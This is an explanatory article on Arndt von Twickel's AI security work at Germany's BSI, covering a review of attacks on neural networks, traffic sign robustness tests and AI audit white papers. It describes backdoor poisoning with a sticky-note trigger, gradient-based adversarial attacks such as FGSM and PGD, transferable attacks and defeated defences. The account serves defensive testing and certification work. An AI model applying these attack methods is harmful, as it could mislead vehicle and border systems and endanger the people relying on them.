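# Arndt von Twickel on AI security testing and standards at Germany's BSI

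## Von Twickel's background and his 2020 review of attacks on neural networks

Arndt von Twickel is a neurobiologist and robotics researcher who moved into IT security. Since 2018 he has worked at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's federal cybersecurity authority. His publications on AI security are about how neural networks fail under attack and whether a testing body could ever vouch for them. He co-wrote almost all of these publications with colleagues.

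The BSI, which is unrelated to the British Standards Institution, began work on 1 January 1991. Its tasks, listed in the BSI's *Our mission statement*, include advising citizens and companies, defending the federal government's networks, developing standards, certifying IT products and supervising operators of critical infrastructure. New laws have widened its powers several times. According to the BSI's account of its mandate, a 2009 amendment allowed it to set binding security standards for federal agencies, and a 2015 law required operators of critical infrastructure to report significant incidents to it.

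Of these tasks, certification is the most relevant to von Twickel's work. To certify a product, an office has to know what the product should do and how to check that it does so, and neural networks are hard to check. According to the BSI, many of its teams work on AI, some on general methods and some on particular systems such as traffic sign recognition. The BSI also runs a yearly workshop with the TÜV-Verband (the association of Germany's technical inspection organisations) and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. One of these workshops led to *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), a white paper that von Twickel co-wrote with many others.

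Before he worked on AI security, von Twickel studied how small neural networks can control a walking leg. His doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne, *Embodied Modular Neural Control of Walking in Stick Insects* (2011), combined biological models of the stick insect with evolutionary robotics, a method in which a program varies and selects controllers over many generations. He disturbed single-leg controllers in insect and robot models to see whether they kept working, then joined them into controllers for six legs. He defended the thesis in April 2011, and the university library published it in 2012. During a fellowship in 2009/2010, he had also set out to compare small biological networks with artificially evolved ones, according to the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Arndt von Twickel*. His later work also deals with robustness under disturbance, but there the disturbances come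 from attackers trying to make the network fail.

He began at the BSI as a technical officer and project manager for biometrics, artificial intelligence and automotive security, according to the Intercharge Network Conference's *Dr. Arndt von Twickel*. Since early 2023 he has headed Division D 23, Transport and Industry 4.0, whose responsibilities include technical guidelines.

### The review and its subject

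*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), by Christian Berghoff, Matthias Neu and Arndt von Twickel, surveys the published attacks on neural networks and the defences against them. All three worked at the BSI. According to the paper's contributions statement, they conceived the article and searched the literature together, Berghoff wrote the first draft with some help from Neu, and von Twickel edited the text and made all the figures and tables. Several of the paper's best explanations are in the figures.

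The 2020 review divides AI into two families. In symbolic AI, people write the rules, for instance as a decision tree, and an expert can follow how the program reaches its result. Connectionist AI, which includes all neural networks, consists of many simple connected processing units and learns its behaviour from data, so nobody has to write the rule for telling a stop sign from a speed limit sign. A developer chooses an untrained network, a learning algorithm and, usually, a set of examples labelled with the correct answers. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, often many millions of them, until its outputs match those answers well enough. The review treats symbolic AI as ordinary software and focuses on connectionist AI.

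They also limit their scope to integrity, one of the three classic goals of IT security. An attack on confidentiality might extract patients' data from a medical model, and an attack on availability might make a spam filter block legitimate mail. An attack on integrity makes a system give wrong outputs chosen by the attacker. This is the main danger in computer vision, where the authors have border control and automated driving in mind.

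Berghoff and colleagues looked for weak points across the whole AI life cycle, from planning through data collection, training and evaluation to operation, whereas earlier surveys had mostly dealt with the model itself. In planning, a developer may choose a ready-made network or a software framework that already contains a flaw. Data sets obtained from others may contain wrong labels (up to 30% in some cases, according to studies cited in the review) or may have been deliberately manipulated. During training, an intruder in the developer's systems can change the settings or the model's parameters, and can even retrain a finished model without access to the original data. Evaluation catches only some of these problems, and good results on test images give no formal assurance about other images.

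Any IT security department would recognize many of these threats and their remedies, such as access control and logging. The authors identify two attacks as specific to AI.

### Poisoned data and altered inputs

In a poisoning attack, somebody manipulates the training data to change what the model learns. A crude attack lowers accuracy overall, which the developer will notice in testing. A backdoor is much harder to find. Von Twickel's figure gives an example with traffic signs. The attacker adds to the training set one or more pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note on them, labelled as speed limit 100. The network still learns ordinary stop signs and speed limits correctly from the other examples, but it also learns that a stop sign with a yellow note means 100. The developer's test pictures contain no such notes, so the model passes. The attacker can then make the model misread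 a real stop sign by putting a yellow note on it. In face recognition, the trigger could be a special pair of sunglasses that makes the system identify anyone wearing them as a person the attacker has chosen.

An adversarial attack, also known as an evasion attack, alters the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. The change can be too small for a person to notice. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (the white-box setting) usually uses its gradient, which measures how the output responds to a change in each part of the input. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, an early example, changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the model's error. Later methods repeat such changes and are more effective.

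Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. An attacker who cannot look inside it can train a substitute on similar data, perhaps with labels obtained by querying the real system, and use the substitute to compute the altered image. The image will often mislead the original model too, even if the two models are of different types, a property researchers call transferability.

Most attacks in the literature took place entirely inside a computer. A sticker on a real sign has to work from changing angles, through a dirty lens and at different temperatures, and nobody can simulate all these conditions. Berghoff and colleagues conclude that physical attacks take much more effort and that researchers have studied them less, though several publications show they can succeed.

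### Three sources of weakness

Berghoff and colleagues attribute neural networks' vulnerability to such attacks to three properties: the enormous number of possible inputs and internal states, the opacity of the models, and their dependence on training data. They called these "root causes" in the March 2020 preprint and, more cautiously, "key factors" in the July journal version.

The first property lends itself to calculation. LeNet-5, a small network from 1998 that reads handwritten digits, takes a picture of 28 × 28 pixels, with 8 bits for each pixel:

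28 × 28 × 8 = 6,272 bits

Every bit can be 0 or 1, which gives 2^6272 possible inputs, a number with 1,889 digits. For VGG-16 and ResNet-152, two networks that recognise objects in colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, the exponent is 1,204,224. Training and test sets can cover only a tiny fraction of these inputs.

A large input space makes a neural network fragile only in combination with learning. A hand-written program that accepted the same pictures would have just as many possible inputs, nearly all of them meaningless speckle. Realistic pictures occupy only a small part of the input space, and even there training determines the network's behaviour only approximately. Because networks are non-linear, a small change in the input can then produce a large change in the output, and an attacker can compute a suitable change efficiently. The review cites several theories of why this works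 so reliably but does not decide between them. One theory is that adversarial examples lie in blind spots that natural data almost never reach, another attributes them to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and a third attributes them to non-robust features that networks learn from the training data.

Von Twickel's figure uses the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see with either the upper left or the lower right square in front. The impression may flip without warning. Mood, earlier experience and chance affect which version a viewer sees, and a slight change to the drawing can favour one of them. The authors compare this with a network's decision boundary, the dividing line between inputs that receive different labels. The boundary a network has learned only approximates the correct one. Adversarial examples lie in the gaps between the two, where a small change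 to the input changes the network's answer although the right answer stays the same.

The comparison with a Necker cube explains the mechanism better than the danger, because the cube has no correct reading. An altered stop sign does have one, and a human driver will usually still recognise it. Von Twickel and his co-authors warn that a two-dimensional drawing of decision boundaries is unrealistic. In a space with thousands of dimensions, there is almost always an adversarial example a short distance from the original image. Such examples rarely turn up by accident, so ordinary testing tends to miss them.

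Attacks are also hard to detect because nobody can translate the parameters of a deep network into terms that explain how it works, whereas a programmer can read a conventional program. An attack is therefore visible essentially only through wrong behaviour, and a backdoor may cause none until somebody triggers it. Decision trees are easier to check and often do better than neural networks on tabular data such as health or financial records. They cannot match neural networks in image recognition, so the authors advise developers to use the least complex model that solves the problem well enough.

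A network learns correlations from its training data and cannot by itself distinguish those that reflect real causes. The review gives the example of a network that recognises yield signs by a text tag in the pictures, "@yieldphoto", and fails when the tag is missing. To save money, developers often use data and partly trained networks from outside suppliers, along with anything the suppliers, or someone with earlier access, put into them.

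### Why the authors combine defences

By 2020, researchers had proposed many defences inside the model. In adversarial training, developers compute adversarial examples in advance and include them in the training data. Compressing an image before it reaches the network removes some of the fine detail that attacks exploit. To counter backdoors, some methods search the network's internal activity for training examples it has learned as exceptions, which a person then inspects.

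Other researchers had broken many of these defences, typically after studying how they worked. Berghoff and colleagues argue that developers must expect attackers who do this, known as adaptive attackers. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They found no general defence that could reliably withstand an adaptive attacker. A defence that depends on secrecy may give its owner a false sense of security.

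They treat protection inside the model as the last line of defence and put other measures in front of it. Laws can deter some attackers. Organisational measures include background checks on developers and human supervision. At a border crossing, for example, an officer watching several face recognition gates would notice a traveller in an odd disguise. Developers can also log every step of data collection and training and digitally sign the records, so that an inspector can later check, with high probability, that nobody poisoned the data. This works only if the original source was honest. An extra sensor can catch a fake fingerprint that a camera alone would accept.

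The reason for the combination is largely cost. The authors judge an attack by its goal, the knowledge it requires, its cost and the available countermeasures, and they consider cost the best single predictor of what an attacker will do. An attacker who can achieve the same goal more cheaply without touching the AI will probably do so. Once defenders close the cheaper route, attacks on the AI become more attractive, so the assessment has to be repeated.

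Redundancy, which means running several networks in parallel and letting them vote, is the proposed measure that fits least well with the rest of the paper. Suppose, for illustration, that an altered picture fools any one of three networks with a probability of 0.1. If the networks fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. If the attack transfers perfectly, all three fail together and the probability stays at 0.1. An attacker who knows about the vote can also design one picture to fool several networks at once.

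The authors acknowledge this problem, writing that redundancy should reduce an attacker's chances "at least slightly". They recommend using networks of different design, trained on separately collected data, but call the further benefit an "intuition" and offer no measurement. Buying from different suppliers may not provide enough variety either, since Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that altered images computed on public models also misled commercial models from several companies. Von Twickel and his co-authors also mention a stricter rule, under which any disagreement between the networks sets off an alarm and puts the system into a safe state. This makes a silent error less likely, but it lets an attacker who can fool just one network stop the vehicle. The case for redundancy is therefore stronger against ordinary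 faults than against deliberate attacks.

### How much a literature review can establish

The review gives stronger evidence that individual defences fail than that layers of protection work in combination. One published break is enough to show that a defence fails against an adaptive attacker, and Berghoff and colleagues could cite many. They did not test all the layers together against an attacker, and they give no figure for how much each one lowers the risk. They also do not explain how they searched for or selected papers. Their confidence in layered protection comes from general IT security, where the approach has a long record, and it is reasonable to expect some of the benefit to carry over. Only measurement can show how robust a given network is, and von Twickel and his co-authors attempted this in separate experiments on traffic signs.

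Even the negative conclusion could go out of date if somebody finds a defence that holds. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, judged that stronger attacks had defeated many published defences. A few approaches had proved more resilient, but they reduced accuracy or required more computation, and NIST still considered resisting evasion without losing accuracy an open problem.

### A driving test for AI

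Berghoff and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever be able to formally certify that an arbitrary AI system works correctly. Certification may only give probabilities, and society would then have to decide how much remaining risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI.

They compare testing AI systems to the driving test. People who pass may still break the rules or cause an accident, but the test enforces a certain standard. An AI system might likewise have to pass a special test before it receives regulatory approval, and its users should learn the risks and the conditions under which the assessment holds.

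The proposal is sensible about certainty, but comparing a neural network to a learner driver makes the network seem more predictable than it is. An examiner who watches a learner for an hour relies on what human drivers have in common, and can assume that someone who stops at ten stop signs will also stop at one with a sticky note on it. This assumption fails for a neural network. A test on ordinary roads would reveal little about how the network handles inputs designed to cause an error, so the examination would have to include attacks, preferably by people who know the system's defences. According to the review, findings about a model apply only to one version of it, so a system that goes on learning from new data would need repeated examination, possibly at high cost.

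Von Twickel and his co-authors write that, in extreme cases, authorities could ban an IT system from particularly safety-critical uses if nobody can guarantee that it meets the acceptable level of risk. They add that such a ban could apply to "pure AI systems", an uncomfortable conclusion for an industry that was investing heavily in automated driving. The word "pure" presumably leaves room for hybrids in which conventional software keeps a network within limits. The review does not specify which uses could be banned or how much risk would be too much.

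## Tests on traffic sign recognition, 2020 to 2023

The measurements began with *Reliability Assessment of Traffic Sign Classifiers*, a technical report by Bielik, Tsankov, Krause and Vechev that the BSI published in 2020. Von Twickel later described it as a study with ETH Zürich and the Zürich company LatticeFlow. According to the BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, it was the agency's first investigation of how far an AI system's reliability can be tested under different environmental conditions. Von Twickel did not co-write the report, but he did co-write the paper that followed. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) summarised the results and discussed how regulators should interpret them. Three of its five authors worked at the BSI and two at LatticeFlow.

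Road traffic is a hard case for such tests because the light and weather change, signs get dirty or damaged, and the camera ages. At a border gate, by contrast, the operator can control the lighting and the position of the camera, so the pictures taken in use resemble those used in training.

The experiments used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. It has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images, some only 25 pixels wide. Two networks were trained on it. The "pre-trained" network is Inception-v3, a large network that had already been trained on a general collection of photographs. It takes images of 299 × 299 pixels and labels 99.0% of the test images correctly. The "self-trained" network is a smaller version of the same design, trained from scratch. It takes images of 32 × 32 pixels and labels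 97.4% correctly. During training, the images were randomly cropped, rotated by up to 15 degrees either way and slightly changed in colour, a common way to make a network less sensitive to such changes.

They then altered the test images. They added noise, as a poor camera would. They changed individual pixels, either a limited number by any amount or all by a small amount. In other tests they shifted, rotated, scaled or blurred the whole picture, or changed its colours and brightness.

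### The robustness score

Accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly. The robustness score is stricter. For rotation, it is the share of those correctly labelled images that the network still labels correctly at every angle tested within a set limit. In the paper's example, a network scores 86.5% for rotations of up to 15 degrees. For the other 13.5%, the testers found at least one angle in that range that produced a wrong label.

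If the testers' search missed a harmful variation, the published score is too high. This hardly matters for rotation, because there is only one angle to vary, but no search can be complete when thousands of pixels can change independently.

| Change to the image | Self-trained network | Pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
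| Brightness, whole image | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| A limited number of pixels, by any amount | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| All pixels, by a small amount | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| Brightness, uneven | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker on the sign | 33.8% | 27.2% |

The more accurate network is also more robust in seven of these nine tests. Yet when every pixel may change slightly, it keeps the right label for only 2.1% of images, or about 260 if the experiment used the whole test set. The smaller network keeps the right label for about half of the images. A buyer who compared the two on accuracy, noise and rotation would have missed this difference.

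Berghoff and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the networks' structure and partly to the resolution of their inputs, although they allowed for resolution in the tests. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels contains 268,203 values, while one of 32 × 32 contains 3,072, so the larger image has far more places to make a small change. This probably contributes to the low score, but no experiment in the paper separates the effect of resolution from those of design and pre-training.

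Random noise can also alter the whole picture, and the pre-trained network scored 98.8% against it. The limits of the two tests are not directly comparable, but the contrast fits the 2020 review's point that adversarial examples rarely occur by accident.

The high scores for rotation and colour are partly due to the training, because the researchers had rotated and recoloured the training pictures. They found that a network's weaknesses partly correlate with how well its training covered a given change. Developers who know which changes a test contains can therefore prepare a network for those changes and leave it weak against others.

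### Uneven light and stickers

The last two rows of the table cover tests designed for road signs. A simple brightness test makes the whole picture lighter or darker, but on a real road part of a sign may reflect the sun while another part lies in shadow. When the test allowed some regions to become brighter and others darker, the self-trained network's score fell from 93.9% to 37.4%.

For the sticker test, they placed a single sticker on the sign and varied its position, size and angle. At least one such sticker produced a wrong label in about two-thirds of the images for one network and almost three-quarters for the other. Unlike the yellow note in the 2020 review, these stickers worked without poisoned training data.

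The score reflects the worst sticker for each image, so a sticker placed at random would cause errors less often, perhaps much less. The worst case is the relevant one for a deliberate attacker, who can choose the spot. The score for uneven brightness also reflects the worst case, and some of the harmful patterns may never occur in nature.

For the priority road sign, the paper traces the self-trained network's errors to direct sunlight, very low brightness, objects in front of the sign and similar-looking backgrounds. To correct these errors, it suggests adding more pictures of these kinds to the training data.

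### Two changes at once

A sign on a real road may be both off-centre and far away, so the tests also covered pairs of changes. The score was 94.7% with translation (shifting the picture) alone, 93.0% with scaling alone and 85.5% with both, which the paper describes as a drop of 7.5 percentage points from the lower single score. Up to 5.3 points of that drop may come from images that had already failed under translation alone, so at least 2.2 points must come from images that had passed both single tests.

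Translation alone defeats 5.3% of images and scaling alone 7.0%. Even if these were entirely different images, the share that passes both single tests would be

100% − 5.3% − 7.0% = 87.7%

Only 85.5% of images pass the combined test, so at least 2.2% pass each test alone but fail when the changes occur together. That share would be larger if some images fail both single tests. The 2.2% figure assumes that all three tests used the same images and limits, which is uncertain because the 93.0% for scaling matches neither network's score in the basic tests.

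The paper's other example, rotation and blur, does not support the same conclusion. The single scores are 96.1% for rotation and 96.9% for blur, so at least 93.0% of images pass both tests. The combined score is 93.5%, so every failure could come from an image that had already failed one of the single tests. Testing one change at a time can miss failures, but how many it misses depends on the pair of changes. The paper has no figures for three or more changes at once.

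### What the scores mean for real cars

The researchers call it "audacious" to use such brittle networks where safety or security is at stake. They also caution that they trained their two networks with very limited resources, and they expect carmakers' systems to be more robust on average. This is plausible, but they didn't test any carmaker's system.

The results depend on the choice of network. In the experiments reported in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), the networks that researchers in this field usually attack were more vulnerable than general-purpose ones. The 2021 scores are therefore weak evidence about any particular car. They are better evidence that a highly accurate network can still have serious weaknesses, since two examples with at least 97% accuracy are enough to show that.

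The scores may even be too favourable, because the tests dealt mainly with changes that occur naturally, and Berghoff and colleagues expect specialised attacks to reduce robustness further. They also expect weakness against such attacks to be much harder to fix than a problem such as poor performance in sunlight. They want standard criteria for robustness against both random and deliberate changes, with compulsory checks against those criteria for safety-critical uses.

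### From scores to requirements

A system can pass or fail a test only once someone has decided what score is good enough. The BSI took up this problem in AIMobilityAuditPrep, a project with the car parts manufacturer ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜVIT). When the project began, Silke Bargstädt-Franke, who headed the responsible BSI department, said that testing standards for this technology "cannot be developed on paper", according to eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*.

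The BSI published the project's final results in December 2022. Two months later, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023) described the method and a trial audit in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-based Systems in Mobility Applications*. Von Twickel, a co-author, presented the audit in Brussels on 7 June 2023 at a conference held by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The project drew up 50 generic requirements because the existing vehicle rules, such as the safety standard ISO 26262, deal with conventional software. Some adapt older requirements. For example, where ISO 26262 recommends stress tests, the project requires a system's performance to stay within an "allowed worst-case error". Others have no counterpart in ordinary software, such as the rule that the data for training, testing and evaluation must be independent of each other. The requirements cover performance, robustness,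 explanation, monitoring and documentation, but not fairness or privacy.

ISO 26262 sorts vehicle functions into four risk levels, from A (lowest) to D. The level depends on how often a hazard can arise, how well the driver can control it and how badly it could injure people. The project graded each requirement by these levels so an auditor can select the ones a given function needs.

For a first trial of the audit procedure, the team compared ten uses of AI in vehicles, including collision avoidance, lane keeping and driver monitoring. They rated each for its importance to safety, its complexity, how easily somebody could attack it, the resources a test would need and how well the results would apply to other uses. Lane keeping, road user detection and a traffic sign assistant made the shortlist. Alagarswamy and colleagues chose the traffic sign assistant, which only displays signs to the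 driver, because it was the simplest. They rated its importance to safety as low and planned to test the procedure on harder cases later.

The system was a single network, ResNet-18, which the team trained on GTSRB. Its standard accuracy was above 99%, according to *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023). In a real car, another program first has to find the sign in the camera image and crop it, but the trial did not include this step. An audit of the classifier alone cannot catch every attack on the whole system. For example, someone could mislead the car by projecting a speed limit onto a wall, even if the classifier read it perfectly.

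### The two failures

For each requirement, the auditors choose and justify any parameters, describe the procedure, and then give a verdict of pass or fail. The team applied three of the 50 requirements and tested the one on worst-case error in two ways. They required an accuracy above 90%.

The first worst case was heavy rain, which they simulated with image-processing software. The network labelled 2,031 of 2,580 pictures correctly (78.72%) and failed. For the second, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), an adversarial attack that makes repeated small changes while keeping their total within a limit. The network labelled only 552 of the 2,580 pictures correctly (21.40%) and failed again. These figures are from von Twickel's slides, and the conference paper rounds them to about 79% and 21%.

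A shortfall of 11 points on 2,580 pictures is too large to be due to chance. But the team chose the threshold for illustration, and the system would have passed the rain test at a threshold of 75%. Even at 90% accuracy, it could show a driver in heavy rain up to one wrong sign in ten. Alagarswamy and colleagues write that experts would have to justify the threshold for a real product and judge whether the simulated raindrops were realistic.

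The team trained this network without rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered pictures, so it was less prepared for bad conditions than the two networks of 2021. A developer who expected the audit could add simulated rain to the training data and would probably score better. The PGD result is harder to interpret because the paper gives the attack limit as 0.3 without a unit. If this means 30% of the full brightness range for each pixel, a person could easily see the change. The team also notes that PGD alters image files in a computer, and considers attacks on physical signs a greater threat and more important to test.

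The rain test was also milder than the term "worst-case error" suggests. It measured ordinary accuracy on rainy pictures. Under the 2021 robustness score, an image would have counted as a failure if any tested rain pattern caused an error, so the same network could score lower by that method.

### The two passes

The system passed the requirement on independent data. The auditors cite as evidence the documentation and code, which showed three disjoint data sets with the same underlying distribution. Disjoint sets have no image in common, but this is a weak form of independence. GTSRB's creators took their pictures from video, and the training part contains about 30 successive pictures of each physical sign. If a developer divides these pictures at random, near-identical views of one sign can end up in both the training and the test data, and the network can score well by memorising the sign.

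Alagarswamy and colleagues recognise this danger and write that images from a recording of a single scene should not appear in different sets. But neither they nor von Twickel, in his slides, say whether the team kept all the pictures of each physical sign in the same set. The auditors found no duplicate files, but the published evidence does not show whether the test was fair. If pictures of the same sign were in different sets, the tests would have been easier, which could cast doubt on the 99% accuracy but not on the two failures.

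The other pass was for explanation, which required the network's decision to depend on the sign's symbol, colour or shape. The team used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of a picture that most influence the network's output. They examined 60 random images from each of the 43 classes and gave a pass because the most influential regions lay in the centre of the picture.

This pass proves little because the pictures are cut-outs with the sign in the middle, so even a flawed network is likely to depend mainly on the centre. The heat map can reveal a gross fault, such as a network that identifies signs by the trees behind them. It cannot distinguish a network that recognises the number on a speed limit sign from one that responds to some accidental pattern in the same place. A sticker in the middle of a sign could cause an error and still produce a reassuring map. The researchers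 mention that an auditor could measure automatically how much the background contributes, but in the trial they judged the maps by eye. They also did not test whether the procedure could detect a known fault in a network.

The system passed this check although it misread a fifth of the signs in simulated rain. The BSI has since become more cautious about such methods. Its 2025 white paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, describes the problems of explanations computed after a network has made its decision. It questions their use in assessing products and aims partly to alert the experts working out how to apply the EU's AI Act. Auditors have particular reason for care, because the manufacturer who supplies the network has an interest in maps that look right.

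### AIMobilityAudit and its results

The follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was already running when von Twickel gave his talk. He said it would examine more complex, industrial-quality systems, test how well current defences work and produce a technical guideline for vehicle approval. B2B Cyber Security, which quoted von Twickel as the BSI's project manager, reported that ZF's AI laboratory was to carry out the project for the BSI by September 2024, again with TÜVIT.

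In January 2025 the BSI submitted a technical guideline and a companion document, both titled *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive* (2025), to the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles. They probably came out of the AIMobilityAudit project. The timing and subject fit, and *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, an article by the consultancy ADVISORI, credits the project with a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria. Such a process helps a manufacturer or auditor work out requirements for a particular system. This is more modest than the compulsory criteria that von Twickel and his co-authors called for in 2021.

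The BSI has also continued to work on auditing outside the car industry. In July 2026 it published a draft of A5, a general framework for assessing AI systems, and invited comments until the end of August, as the consultancy usd reported in *A5* (2026).

International rules on AI in vehicles are at an earlier stage. Germany and the United Kingdom proposed a UN working group on the subject in March 2025. By January 2026 the group was still defining terms and collecting use cases, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*, and Canada's representative encouraged the experts not to treat regulation as mature enough yet.

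## Two expert assessments of whether AI systems can be audited

The trial audit of the traffic sign assistant fits a plan that the BSI had worked out with the TÜV-Verband and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), a research institute in Berlin. The three bodies held workshops on auditing AI on 6 October 2020, in Berlin and online, and on 26 October 2021. After each workshop, experts from the three bodies and the speakers wrote a white paper. Von Twickel was the BSI's contact author for both papers.

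The first white paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (May 2021), has 22 authors. Nine worked for TÜV organisations and five for the BSI, and most of the others came from universities and Fraunhofer institutes. The TÜV companies sell inspections and would gain from compulsory AI audits, so their admission that the necessary tools were not ready is somewhat more credible.

### The finding of 2021

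Berghoff and colleagues found no generally accepted standards, criteria, methods or tools for auditing AI systems. The law requires guarantees of proper operation and regular audits for some conventional technologies, such as aircraft control software. Developers train neural networks largely by intuition and experience, so an auditor has no standard design process to check them against.

If nobody can guarantee that a system always works, a regulator could ask whether it at least does better than people or older technology. The white paper proposes to measure risk as the damage a failure would cause multiplied by its probability, and to include deliberate attacks. It also warns that a good average can hide poor results for some groups. For example, a skin cancer detector may do well overall but much worse on black patients.

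Many qualities that auditors want conflict with each other or with the developer's aims. A more complex model can be harder to interpret and defend. A wider task requires more data for training and testing and makes verification harder. Stronger defences often reduce performance. If a system's surroundings change, its developer has to retrain and retest it frequently, which costs money. Auditors can audit better with full access to the model and its development, but manufacturers want to protect their intellectual property.

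Some of these conflicts are easier to resolve than others. A law or contract could give auditors access to a model under a duty of secrecy, but when a defence lowers a network's accuracy, resolving the conflict requires better methods.

Systems that continue to learn during operation are especially hard to audit. They must absorb new information without losing what is still useful, and researchers had achieved a good balance only for simple models. Mathematical guarantees required strong assumptions about how the systems' environment would change. The assessment left open how often an auditor should re-examine such a system.

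### Formal verification

The robustness scores for traffic signs came from a search for harmful variations, and a search can miss some. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that no variation within set limits produces a wrong output. The number of variations may be infinite, so a program cannot try them one by one. A technique called abstract interpretation represents all of them together as a range or geometric shape and calculates how each layer of the network changes it.

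Take a single unit that computes max(0, 2x − 1), where x can be any number between 0.4 and 0.6:

0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.6

−0.2 ≤ 2x − 1 ≤ 0.2

0 ≤ max(0, 2x − 1) ≤ 0.2

The output must therefore lie between 0 and 0.2. These three lines of arithmetic cover every input in the range, while even a million separate tests would leave some inputs untested.

The method becomes less precise when units are combined. Suppose a second unit computes max(0, 1 − 2x) from the same input. Its output also lies between 0 and 0.2, so adding the two ranges gives a total between 0 and 0.4. The true total never exceeds 0.2, because at least one of the two outputs is always zero. A program that tracks only the ranges does not account for this. If a safety rule required a total below 0.3, the program could not prove that the network complies, although it does.

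Such an error is safe because the calculated range may be too wide but never too narrow. In a deep network, however, the excess can grow from layer to layer until the range includes wrong answers and the program can prove nothing. More exact shapes preserve more of the connections between units but take longer to compute. A fully exact calculation may have to consider two cases for each unit, zero output and positive output, so 100 such units could produce up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. In 2021 the techniques could give complete guarantees only for small and medium-sized networks, much smaller than those in practical use.

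Developers can get around the limit with certifiable training, which makes a network's behaviour easier to prove. But even a successful proof usually shows only pointwise robustness, meaning that it covers variations of one particular input. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover the next photograph, and nobody can list all the pictures a car will take. Most proofs also dealt with small independent changes to each pixel, and researchers had only recently begun to cover rotation and similar changes. Berghoff and colleagues concluded that a full audit by formal verification was not possible at the time.

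### Claims, arguments and evidence

Where neither proofs nor existing standards are sufficient, the white paper recommends a structured argument. In the claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) method, a claim is a statement about the system, such as "the assistant reads speed limit signs reliably in rain". The evidence might be a test result, a formal proof, a record of the development process or earlier experience. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would have to include reasons to believe that the test pictures resemble the rain the car will meet. If the developer has simulated the rain, this link is probably the weakest part of the case.

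An extended version requires assessors to look for counterclaims, meaning reasons the system might be unsafe. This should make them less likely to collect only favourable evidence. In the trial audit, it might have led the assessors to question the heat maps before they gave a pass.

CAE can accommodate almost any kind of system and evidence, which is useful in a new field but makes results hard to compare. It does not specify how strong the evidence must be, so two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system. Auditors can still use it until there are agreed thresholds.

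### The plan

The white paper ends with a plan for reaching general standards:

1. Choose favourable operating conditions. Developers and users should define the task together, narrow it and limit the complexity of the model. In an extreme case, they may decide not to use AI at all.
2. Invest in research, for instance on better measures of security, realistic artificial data, strong attacks for use in testing, and systems that combine neural networks with conventional software.
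3. Begin with selected uses in which safety or security is at stake, and find out which existing criteria and tools work there.
4. Generalise from these cases and build a modular toolbox that auditors can adapt to other uses.
5. Write technical guidelines first and standards afterwards.

The first white paper gave high priority to the first two steps, so research would not have to wait for easier operating conditions. The order of the later steps is sensible, because criteria are tested in practice before they become binding, but it is also slow. The European Commission had published its draft AI Act in April 2021, a month before the first white paper appeared, and the draft set out general requirements without the technical means of checking them. A year after the first white paper, the second estimated that audit methods for everything in the Act would have to be ready within two to three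 years.

The plan also relies on lessons from one use carrying over to others. The authors say that the conflicts between security, performance and auditability depend on the task and the model. A test designed for small pictures of road signs may have little value for a medical system. Von Twickel allowed for this in his 2023 talk, describing a repeated exchange between a general model of AI and individual fields such as healthcare, finance, biometrics and mobility.

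### The certification readiness matrix

In the second white paper, *From Principles to Practice* (May 2022), Berghoff and colleagues propose a "certification readiness matrix" to track progress. Its rows are the phases of the AI life cycle and the system's embedding in an organisation, a particular use and the physical world, and its columns are seven technical aspects. Each applicable cell has a score from 0, where no audit is possible, to 10, where an auditor can check that aspect fully. The scores measure how fully an aspect can be audited, so a system could in principle have a 10 for robustness and still fail the robustness test.

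| Aspect | What an auditor would examine | State of audit methods in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Records of data, design decisions, training and operation | Among the most advanced |
| Risk management | How the organisation identifies, ranks and reduces risks | Among the most advanced |
| Performance | Results on relevant measures, such as accuracy | Partly advanced |
| Security | Resistance to attacks, including those specific to AI | Much work needed |
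| Safety | Protection of people, organisations and property from harm | Much work needed |
| Robustness | Behaviour when inputs vary naturally, including in new situations | Much work needed |
| Interpretability and explainability | Whether people can understand how the system reaches a decision | Much work needed |

Auditors have long experience with records and risk management, and they can adapt their methods to AI. The last four aspects require new techniques, and the authors considered major breakthroughs unlikely in the near future. As a result, an auditor in 2022 could check how carefully a company had documented a neural network much better than how the network would behave under attack, and a well-documented network could still misread signs in the rain.

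### How far the scores can be trusted

The authors based the scores on ten talks at the 2021 workshop, using their experience and intuition. They designed the matrix only after the workshop, so nobody had asked the speakers to cover its cells. Some talks dealt with research and others with industrial practice or standards, and no talk covered all the aspects.

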